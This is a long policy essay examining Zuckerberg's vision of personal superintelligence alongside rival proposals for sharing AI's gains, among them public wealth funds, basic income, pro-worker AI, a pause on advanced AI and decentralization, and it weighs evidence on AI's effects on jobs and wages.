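| Companies | $50 trillion | $100 trillion | $85 trillion | $2.125 trillion |
| Private land | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $51 trillion | $1.275 trillion |
| Total | $80 trillion | $160 trillion | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

Dividing $3.4 trillion among 250 million adults gives each $13,600 a year, which Altman put at about $13,500. Roughly $8,500 would be in shares and $5,100 in cash. The total is below the 2025 federal poverty guideline of $15,650 for a person living alone. Altman expected AI to make goods much cheaper, so the money would buy more, and faster growth would raise the payment. If company values quadrupled and land values still only doubled, each adult would get $22,100.

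The calculation holds only if the fund pays out everything it collects each year. If it kept the $3.4 trillion and paid out a 4% return, as a permanent fund might, the first payment would be $544. Altman's fund is in effect a tax that distributes its proceeds to citizens, partly as property. After ten years of the tax, about 22% of each company would have moved from its original shareholders to the public.

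The public might not keep those shares. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments, but he said they could use what they had already received however they wanted. People who needed cash for food would presumably sell their shares to wealthier people. Tenants could also lose much of the dividend to landlords, because Altman expected land to double in value even though he wanted nearly everything else to become cheap. He hoped that the tax would hold land prices down.

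The plan also pays only citizens over 18, so a single mother of three would receive the same as a man with no children. That is a weakness in a scheme meant to reach people who cannot earn, though a child payment would be easy to add. Altman would start with small payments, apply the full rates only once the economy had grown by 50%, and write limits on the tax into the Constitution to stop people from repeatedly voting themselves more money.

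### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea on 6 April 2026, in the policy paper that Gardels quotes. Its proposals, summarized in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, include a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, and a "Right to AI" that would treat access as essential infrastructure. They would give people both access to AI and a share of its output. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces them, and Gardels notes that the company did not specify how to pay for the fund.

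In July Altman was reported to be suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relaying a Financial Times report). Hill and Menke estimate that stakes in six companies, including Meta, would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over a decade. That averages $560 a year for each of 250 million adults, about 1/24 of what Altman calculated in 2021. Hill and Menke object that such a fund would run out, and they want a permanent one.

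Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half, and Fortune reported that his plan would pay people $1,000 a year. Half of the same six companies would be worth around $8 trillion. Paying every adult $1,000 a year would take about 3% of that, which a fund could plausibly sustain indefinitely. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, although no legal mechanism for them existed in June 2026, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A stake held by the Treasury would not necessarily give citizens money or control. The government already owns about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board, as reported in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

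Anthropic made separate policy recommendations for unemployment rates of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level, when the actual rate was 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026). The company would begin with capital accounts and with wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into worse jobs, and then expand unemployment insurance if unemployment reached recession levels, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. It turns to basic income, public funds and shared equity only at the unprecedented level, where it admits to being less certain about the right answers.

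Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that Amodei also suggested taxing AI companies to fund a universal income and giving tax incentives to employers who avoid layoffs. These proposals are hard to reconcile with a plan to automate everything and then distribute the proceeds, because Anthropic treats transfers as insurance against job losses that the incentives would help delay.

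In October 2026 Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the company had been valued at close to $1 trillion. The stake might therefore be worth $50 billion, enough to pay each American adult about $200 once. Anthropic has said that the fund might give money to charities or to "specific populations". Nobody outside the company would have a right to any of it, because the fund is a limited-liability company inside Anthropic. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the pledge was more an intention to act later than an action now.

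OpenAI's most recent proposals move further from universal payments. In November its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for tax incentives for people who learn to use AI and for new ways to give employees shares and part of the profits, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that none of this would oblige companies to share the wealth automation creates. Employee ownership would also not help people without an employer.

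### The objection in the word "dole"

Zuckerberg's use of the word "dole" suggested that money without work makes people passive. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to found and fund, ran one of the largest American tests of this idea. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. It chose them by lottery from a group of 3,000 and paid the other 2,000 $50 a month, so that researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the extra money. The participants were aged 21 to 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas and Illinois. The $12,000 a year that the lottery winners received happens to be close to Altman's $13,500.

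Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results on employment in 2024. The people who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less. Most of the extra time went to leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality and no clear increase in education or training, although younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people. Their stress and worries about affording food eased in the first year, but the improvement did not last.

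These results don't fit the idea that people stop making an effort once the money arrives, but they also give little support to the hope that a basic income sets off a burst of learning and invention. If machines did the work, a fall in working hours would not be a loss, and it would matter more whether people used their time well. The trial provides little evidence about that, because most recipients still had jobs, as did their friends and neighbours. The payments were also too small to live on, and everyone knew they would end. Nor can a trial with 1,000 recipients show what would happen to prices or taxes if everyone were paid. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but at $1,000 a year it is also too small to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not lower employment overall, though more people worked part-time.

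In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed, leaving most families on unemployment relief. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. Many men lost track of their days. Zuckerberg could fairly cite Marienthal as a warning that people may not easily replace the structure and purpose that work gives them.

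However, the villagers were also poor, and their relief was temporary, in a country that still expected them to find jobs. A retired teacher with a good pension also lives without working, but her neighbours think she has earned it, and hardly anyone would call her pension a dole. People who live on dividends from their own shares are rarely said to be on the dole either. The design of a transfer may therefore matter as much as its size. A payment that people own by right and can plan around for life would be much less like the relief in Marienthal than one that a government or company could withdraw next year.

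## Critics who reject both options

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg asks whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or become "a tool that empowers everyone". The software consultant Jeremy Daly calls this a false choice in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, because laws can limit the power of AI companies whether or not everyone has a superintelligent agent. Other critics reject the choice for different reasons. Three economists want AI that makes workers more valuable, the head of a safety nonprofit wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and an AI researcher who does want superintelligence doubts that a company can distribute it widely.

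### Making workers more valuable

*Building pro-worker AI* (2026), by MIT professors Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, defines pro-worker technologies as those "that make human skills and expertise more valuable". A tool that only makes a worker faster doesn't necessarily meet this definition. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types of technology:

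- Labour-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at tasks they already do.
- Capital-augmenting technology makes machines better at tasks they already do.
- Automating technology gives machines tasks that people used to do.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets less skilled workers do tasks that used to require experts.
- Task-creating technology gives people new work that requires new expertise.

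They consider only task-creating technology unambiguously pro-worker. Expertise-levelling technology has winners and losers, as Agenda Digitale's *AI a favore dei lavoratori, non contro* explains. For example, an AI that helped nurses diagnose common illnesses could raise nurses' pay and lower doctors'.

The economists use aircraft mechanics to illustrate the differences, an example retold in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI, 노동 대체 아닌 협업 도구로*. If an AI can guide anyone who knows how to use basic tools, the mechanic only inspects and does manual work under its direction, and wages may fall. An assistant that does the paperwork and advises on regulations gives the mechanic more time for harder repairs, but may also let beginners compete for some of an expert's work. An AI that helps the mechanic learn to service spacecraft creates new work without making the old skills less valuable.

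Acemoglu and colleagues think companies will build too little pro-worker AI if left alone. They blame the incentives of employers and developers, the tendency to continue along an existing path, and an ideology that favours automation. They discuss nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement, and intellectual property rights that protect workers' expertise. With such rights, a call centre might have to pay its best employee before training an AI on her calls.

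In an essay for *Nature*, which Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı* summarizes, Acemoglu says the US tax system gives companies a cost advantage of 20–25% when they automate a job that a worker could do at a similar cost. He wants governments to tax income from labour and capital more evenly. He also wants the United States, Britain and the European Union to set up independent AI agencies, modelled on the US National Institutes of Health, to fund useful projects that companies neglect, including tools for workers.

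Johnson suggested prizes at the paper's launch (covered in Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper*, 2026). His model is the $1 million prize that the US military's research agency offered for a driverless car in 2004. Nobody won that year, but the contest helped start an industry. However, it is much harder to check whether an AI has made human skill more valuable than whether a car has reached the finish line.

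The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology to make incomes more equal, but he writes that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is, even after reading a paper that claims to explain it. An official awarding a subsidy would have to guess how employers would use a product. One airline might use the mechanic's assistant to take on harder repairs, and another to replace experienced mechanics with cheaper beginners. This problem is serious for subsidies and prizes, but much less so for neutral taxation, which doesn't require anyone to classify a product.

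The three economists agree with Zuckerberg that AI should extend what people can do, and David Autor said at the launch that they were not asking anyone to slow down. Unlike him, they expect governments to change what employers and developers find profitable. They also want people to keep earning from their skills, which transfer payments cannot achieve. Acemoglu argued in 2019 that a universal basic income was a bad idea.

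A supporter of personal superintelligence could reply that this plan leaves institutions in charge, because employers choose the tools and agencies choose what to fund. A mechanic with her own agent could learn about spacecraft or open a repair shop without asking either of them. The supporter could add that a superintelligence would outperform people at most new tasks as well as most old ones. But that would be just as much a problem for Zuckerberg, who also expects new jobs to replace old ones. Acemoglu has expected much less from AI. In 2024 he estimated that it could automate only 4.6% of American work tasks within a decade, according to Agenda Digitale, though that was before companies sold agents like Muse. It is also uncertain how far policy can steer AI.

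### Tools instead of replacements

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks Zuckerberg's plan leads to the outcome Zuckerberg says he wants to avoid. Chan and Ortutay report that he told the Associated Press Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and to favour "controllable AI tools", which he thinks can produce scientific breakthroughs and help individuals flourish.

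In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre draws the line using three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without supervision), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A system that is strong in all three can take a person's place. A system that lacks one of them, or has it only weakly, is a tool. AlphaFold, for example, is an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can do little else. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives.

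Zuckerberg calls superintelligence a tool, but by Aguirre's standard a personal superintelligence would be a replacement. It would be better than its user at nearly everything and would, in Zuckerberg's words, "work 24/7 on your behalf". Giving each person their own would not change that. Suppose a woman runs a small travel agency and lets an AI agent answer customers and negotiate with hotels. At first she approves every deal. Her competitors' agents reply within seconds, and she loses customers while she reviews each deal, so eventually she lets her agent decide. She still owns the business but no longer runs it, even though no institution directed the change centrally.

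Casey Newton makes a similar objection in Platformer, writing that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of how to distribute power and neglects whether people can control the systems they are building. Giving more people a system that nobody can control would not solve that problem.

In his 2025 essay, Aguirre proposed legal caps on the computation that companies may use to train and run an AI. He also wanted developers to be strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Inspectors can measure computation more easily than autonomy, but computation is only an indirect measure of intelligence, because better methods get more intelligence out of the same chips. It is also hard to tell which systems have all three properties, because a programmer can make an ordinary chatbot much more autonomous by connecting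 it to a browser and a credit card and letting it work in a loop. Regulators would therefore have to watch how people use models as well as how labs train them.

Aguirre accepts much of what Zuckerberg hopes AI will do for science and for individuals, but he rejects the superintelligence that both visions depend on. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Aguirre goes further, because a slower pace would still lead to superintelligence and he wants to keep it from being built at least until people know how to control it.

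Supporters of personal superintelligence have two good replies. First, autonomy is much of what makes an agent useful to people with little time or skill. Someone who struggles with official forms may need an agent that files his disability claim and follows up on it, and a tool that he has to operate himself may not help him much. He could still insist on approving payments. Second, a pause needs an authority strong enough to inspect data centres and shut down violators, probably in many countries, and such an authority could abuse its power. Aguirre could answer that inspectors already monitor nuclear material without deciding what physicists work on. Anyone who proposes a pause still has to explain who would oversee the inspectors.

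### Dispersal without a company at the centre

Ben Goertzel wants AI development to speed up. In a debate that Shapira published in 2026, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he predicted AI as general as human intelligence by 2029 and superintelligence within months of that. He answered Zuckerberg's essay the day it came out, in a post titled "Zuck's Version of 'The Future is for Everyone' Has a Few Small Issues…". According to Shimabukuro, he compared Meta's plan to home ownership in a company town and objected that its "everyone" has exceptions, because export controls would limit access abroad while American defence and intelligence agencies would have privileged access. Goertzel called the result "the same old walled garden with a much bigger brain" and noted that Zuckerberg says almost nothing about how to build a superintelligence's values.

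Control would be decentralized in Goertzel's sense only if people could run a model, change it and produce its successor without one company's permission. Open weights let people do the first two, but if Meta stopped releasing new versions of Muse Glimmer, its users would be left with an ageing model while Meta's own agent improved. They would then need to train a successor together. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on computers spread over three continents, so this is possible, but that model was a third of the size of Muse Glimmer.

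Goertzel has been building an alternative since 2017 through SingularityNET, a network where people can buy and sell AI services using a cryptocurrency. Many cryptocurrency projects decide on changes by giving people votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. If an AI network did the same, its richest members could control it.

Serious Insights argues that decentralization also requires open standards, agents that work together, and a right for users to take their identity and everything an agent has learned about them to another provider. Without that right, someone who switched after five years with Muse would have to start again with an agent that had no information about them. None of this requires users to own data centres, so Meta could offer much of it while still running the agent.

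Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also supports the aim but calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. A supporter of his plan could reply that users do not have to trust him if they can switch to a rival or an open model. Meta can also give millions of people a capable agent for free, which decentralized projects have not yet shown they can do. And if Meta's agent harms someone, the victim knows whom to sue, whereas a network with no owner may have nobody who can pay damages or switch it off. These points about fast distribution and accountability are strong, but they do not answer Goertzel's complaint about power unless the rivals are nearly as good and switching is easy.

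Goertzel's plan to spread a superintelligence over a million home computers does not determine what goals it will have, and the superintelligence could still be a single system that nobody can overrule. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started off "kind of nasty", but he admitted he had not quite convinced himself.

### Limits through ordinary law

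Daly names several ways to limit AI companies without relying on either a central or a personal superintelligence. Governments could order independent audits, hold companies liable for harm, enforce existing privacy law and fund public research. They could also demand evidence that a system works before schools and hospitals use it. An audit could show that a shopping agent favours merchants who pay its maker. Such audits matter most if companies fund free agents with advertising. Tech Policy Press warns that the public should not trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer its users. Public research funding would let universities study powerful models, and perhaps build them, without depending on a company's goodwill.

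Serious Insights proposes basing the rules on what an agent can do, with fewer rules for a tutoring agent than for one that handles money or tests computer security. It also calls for Meta to publish regular incident reports that separate failures from misuse and privacy breaches. It welcomes the new power of Meta's directors over safety criteria but points out that a company board is not public oversight. Daly adds that Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and can therefore decide who those directors are, though he cannot replace a judge who rules against him.

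These critics agree that concentrated AI is dangerous, but they don't accept that giving everyone an agent will make AI safe. They also doubt that superintelligence is as close as Zuckerberg claims. On income, Daly notes that workers won the eight-hour day through political struggle, and he expects politics to decide who gains from AI too. His point applies to income transfers as much as to personal agents.

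Zuckerberg leaves more room for law than Daly claims. He accepts legal limits on agents, wants tighter control of materials that people could use to make biological weapons, and has since recommended independent evaluators. They disagree mainly about who has to prove their case. Zuckerberg would restrict people's access to superintelligence only "when truly required", while Daly would make companies show that a product works before a hospital relies on it.

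The best reply for Zuckerberg's side is that ordinary law is slow and often weak. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 7% of that year's revenue, for violating an earlier privacy order. The commission also sued to break up the company in December 2020. A judge ruled for Meta almost five years later, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor. A supporter could conclude that rivals check a company faster than courts do, and that no court could keep up with AI that improves every few months. But the slowness of courts is a better reason to write rules early and pay for faster enforcement than to do without rules. If someone's AI agent discovered that a company had overcharged them, they might still need a court to get the money back.

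## Whether personal agents displace less work

In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg describes a race between automation and what individuals can do. He expects people to have a much harder time if the labs focused on automating office work lead. If everyone has a personal superintelligence, he thinks people's abilities could keep up with automation, so they would gain new kinds of work before their current jobs changed. His argument assumes a company can build AI that empowers people without also building AI that replaces them.

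One of his own examples of future jobs makes that hard to believe. He imagines "one-person product studios" that design custom toys, furniture or clothes. Suppose a woman runs a furniture studio with four designers. Her agent learns to draw chairs, prepare files for the workshop and answer customers. When a designer leaves, she doesn't hire another, and after a few years she runs the studio alone. She earns more than before and makes every creative decision herself, but the effect on the designers is much the same as if a company had built the agent to automate their jobs.

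Zuckerberg expects companies to shrink like this, but he also expects many more of them. If 1,000 five-person studios became one-person studios, 4,000 more would have to open to employ the other 4,000 people in the same trade. If each owner produced as much as five people used to, customers would have to buy five times as much custom furniture. They might, because custom furniture is expensive today and most people own none. The designers could also move into trades that don't exist yet, and Zuckerberg is right that people have always found new things to want.

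Records of how people use AI also suggest that empowerment and automation are two uses of the same technology. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to sort samples of Claude's own conversations. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, and as augmentation if the user learns something, checks work or develops a draft together with Claude. In August 2025, 49% of conversations in the consumer app were automation and 47% were augmentation. By November, augmentation was ahead again, at 52% to 45%. Automation was much more common among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, making up 77% of their use in the August sample.

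The gap between consumers and businesses supports Zuckerberg's view, since it suggests that AI automates less work when individuals use it. But businesses connect a model to their software largely so that the model can work without a person, and the Index classifies conversations without tracking their effects on jobs. If the studio owner spends an afternoon improving a chair design with Claude, the Index counts that as augmentation, even if she would otherwise have paid a designer.

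### The Turing Trap and the Turing Transformation

The best-known case for treating automation and augmentation as different goals is *The Turing Trap* (2022), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that trying to copy people leads engineers to replace them. When a machine does what workers already do, they lose bargaining power and more of the gains go to the machine's owner. If it instead lets people do something new, employers still need them, so workers can insist on a share of the gains.

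He also argues that automation creates less value. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, including herding sheep, weaving tunics and bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would still have been far worse than ours. This is because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. Zuckerberg makes almost the same point when he says that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation.

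They disagree about whether the market will produce this outcome by itself. Brynjolfsson thinks managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign a business, and researchers find it easier to copy a skill they already know is possible. Like Acemoglu, he also blames taxes, because the owner of the furniture studio pays payroll tax on her designers but none on her agent. These incentives are the same whether she or a large company has the agent.

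Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one worker's tasks can augment another worker. They describe a job with two tasks, one that needs a scarce skill and one that anyone can do. If AI takes over the first task, people without the skill can do the job.

Some invented numbers illustrate their model. A skilled designer spends one hour drawing and one hour dealing with customers, and produces $100 of value. Someone who can't draw earns $60 in the same two hours elsewhere. If AI does the drawing, either of them can spend both hours with customers. That would produce $200 of value, but splitting the job between a person and an AI causes mistakes and delays that reduce this by 40%, to $120. The AI costs $36, which leaves $84 to pay the worker. The person who can't draw gains $24, while the designer, who may have earned as much as $100, loses up to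 $16. If people who can't draw far outnumber skilled designers, total pay rises and inequality falls. If every available worker can already draw, nobody gains, and employers can use the threat of AI to bargain pay down.

Taxi driving is the clearest real example that Agrawal and colleagues give. London taxi drivers have to pass a test on the city's streets, and most have studied for it for three or four years. Anyone with a phone can now find the best route, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that augmentation can hurt people. Computers did things that no human could do, and they mostly raised the pay of educated workers while displacing clerks and bookkeepers.

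*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". It also asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automating factory work.

Zuckerberg could use the reply to Brynjolfsson too. He could concede that personal agents will affect jobs but argue that, by automating scarce skills, they open many trades to people who were shut out of them. A man who knows what parents want in a toy but can't draw could then open a studio. However, this depends on people still having a second task to do, and a superintelligence would by definition be better than the toymaker at nearly all intellectual work, including working out what parents want. In the model, the worker also keeps the $84, but Agrawal and colleagues admit that the owners of the AI might have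 enough market power to take most of the gain. If the supplier in the example raised its price from $36 to $60, the person who couldn't draw would be no better off than before.

### Whether scarce compute would protect jobs

Zuckerberg's second argument doesn't depend on what agents are designed to do. He writes that compute will be finite however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If people can use it to invent incredibly valuable things, he argues, doing so will make more sense than automating existing jobs.

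This is an application of comparative advantage, the idea that you gain by specializing in whatever you give up least to do. A lawyer may type faster than her secretary and still employ him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything could leave bookkeeping to them and work on cancer drugs. The argument is a sound explanation of why the secretary has a job, but it doesn't cover how much he earns.

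In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including physical work, given enough compute. An employer would then pay a person no more than it would cost to have compute do the same job. The highest possible wage for an hour of work is therefore the price of a unit of compute multiplied by the number of units needed to do that hour's work.

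Suppose a unit of compute costs $10 and AI needs two units to do an hour of bookkeeping. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $20 an hour. If inventors competing for compute drive its price up to $30, but better software cuts the amount needed for an hour of bookkeeping to a tenth of a unit, the most an employer will pay falls to $3 an hour.

| | Price of a unit of compute | Units needed for an hour of work | Highest wage |
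|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10 | 2 | $20 |
| Compute is dearer, software much better | $30 | 0.1 | $3 |
| Price needed to restore the first wage | $200 | 0.1 | $20 |

Zuckerberg is right that valuable inventions would help workers, because the demand for compute would raise its price and therefore the ceiling. But the ceiling would still fall unless the price rose as fast as AI's efficiency. In this example, efficiency improves 20-fold and the price only triples. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If that meant each job needed a hundredth of the compute, the price would have to rise a hundredfold to keep the ceiling where it was.

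He also promises to give people compute at the lowest price possible, which would weaken the protection he expects scarcity to provide. If a $100 monthly subscription to Muse could do 20 hours of a bookkeeper's work, the bookkeeper could charge at most $5 an hour for that work, however much anyone else wanted the compute. The lower price would benefit customers at the bookkeeper's expense.

Her job might survive at the lower wage, because she would still save her employer some compute. But the federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour, so an employer could not legally hire her for $3 and would use the AI instead. She might also decide that $3 an hour isn't worth the cost of commuting.

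Restrepo's full results are less gloomy than this example. He finds that workers would earn at least as much in total as they did before AI could do their work. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. The result applies only to total earnings, so a bookkeeper could still lose while somebody else gained. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If data centres could outbid workers for land and electricity, workers might not be able to afford such a zone, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

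He also separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and he gives design as a possible example of supplementary work. If people alone did the bottleneck work, their fixed number would limit the rest of the economy, so compute is eventually used for all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. A very large country that trades with a small one may still produce both goods itself, and in Restrepo's model AI is like the large country.

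People could keep doing supplementary work permanently. Furniture designers might therefore keep their jobs, but their pay couldn't rise above the cost of the compute that could replace them, because employers would keep them only if they were cheaper. Pay might rise above that limit for work that customers value because a person did it, such as a chair made by a carpenter they know. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for any lack of human touch, which is plausible for a medical diagnosis but less so for a wedding speech.

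The model partly supports Zuckerberg's view of the order of events. The efficient plan gives scientific work priority for scarce compute at first and later uses compute for both science and production. But companies may not follow that plan, because a company that automates a job keeps the wages it saves, while much of the benefit of an invention goes to customers and imitators.

Compute seems scarce enough for the argument to matter at first. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's AI chips could perform 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, all the chips matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, because a computer may need far less computing than a brain to do the same work, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. Companies have also built a great deal of capacity since 2023. Scarcity could protect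 many jobs for some years, but not in the long run.

Restrepo also considers a transition in which compute is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed. Companies would then automate a task as soon as someone worked out how, and pay for some skills could drop suddenly. Zuckerberg's argument gives no reason to expect that workers would be protected in that case.

### What has happened to young workers

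Restrepo describes an economy that may never exist. The most detailed American evidence on what has happened so far comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, at companies that used the payroll firm ADP throughout. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

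The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left 19% fewer young workers in the exposed jobs than if their employment there had kept pace with the other three fifths. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

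Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. In the studio example, the owner would keep her designers but stop hiring graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has, and less good at knowledge that comes from practice. If they are right, this is a problem for the one-person studio, because its owner needs judgment that she probably learned in a junior job, and those jobs are disappearing.

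Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the distinction that critics call vague, using the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less. Where people used AI more as a complement, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is some evidence that how people use AI matters for jobs, but the measure covers use within each occupation and doesn't show whether employers or individuals were in charge.

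Nobody has established that AI caused the gap. The most serious doubt is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who might be struggling for other reasons. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

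There are reasonable answers to these doubts. If AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that they cannot yet tell how much of it AI caused.

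Other studies have mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, contrasts two of them. One, using data up to 2024, linked exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors. The other found less hiring of young people soon after ChatGPT came out. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of AI-exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

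In Restrepo's model, people keep working for less pay, but in the ADP data so far, base pay has held up and hiring has fallen. That may be because companies find it easier to leave a job unfilled than to cut a salary, and the model describes a much later stage. The data also can't be used to test Zuckerberg's hope that people will start their own businesses, because the main sample includes only companies that existed throughout the period, few of which have fewer than ten employees. A 24-year-old who opened a successful toy studio instead of looking for a job would probably not appear in it.

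### More software, but not more use of it

Software is the best place to look for one-person studios, because programmers adopted AI early and anyone can publish an app. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

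Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions for others to use. The gains shrank at each step because people still had to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide whether it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so more code helps little if nobody has time to check it.

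This is fairly reassuring for employment. Companies need people as long as people are the bottleneck, so a team that writes code three times as fast can't simply dismiss two-thirds of its members. But this protection may not last, because newer agents can already do some of the later steps.

The results are worse for the one-person studio. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including those run by Apple and Google. Three of them, most noticeably Apple's, had more new apps after mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or customers need time to find the good ones. They also cite work finding that the number of new books released on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while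 average quality fell.

Zuckerberg may be right that people want an unlimited number of new things, but they have limited hours to use them. If 4,000 designers open toy studios and parents don't buy more toys, the studios will mostly take customers from one another. The study provides little evidence about physical goods, or about software that companies write for themselves, which never appears in an app store. A florist who builds a small program to plan her deliveries benefits even if nobody else uses it.

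### What Meta does with its own AI

Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, and it is trying to automate much of the work of making advertisements. In May 2025 Zuckerberg told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a business would eventually only need to state its objective and connect a bank account. Meta's systems would make the advertisement, find the audience and measure the results. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that Meta aimed to let companies create and target advertisements entirely with AI by the end of 2026.

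This is the same pattern as the furniture studio, on a much larger scale. A baker who could never afford an advertising agency can now run a decent campaign, which benefits her without taking work from anyone. A shoe company that used to pay an agency can also run its own campaign, and the agency's copywriters and media buyers then lose a client. Meta sells both businesses the same product, so it can't help the baker advertise without also helping the shoe company do without its agency.

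Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that single, very talented people at Meta were starting to complete projects that used to require big teams. Meta's explanations for its layoffs vary. In October 2025 it cut jobs among the people who review its products for privacy and other risks, and told them that it needed fewer staff because reviews had been automated, according to Business Insider. It also cut about 600 jobs in its AI division that month, but said this was because a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta clearly attributed only the first of these cuts to automation.

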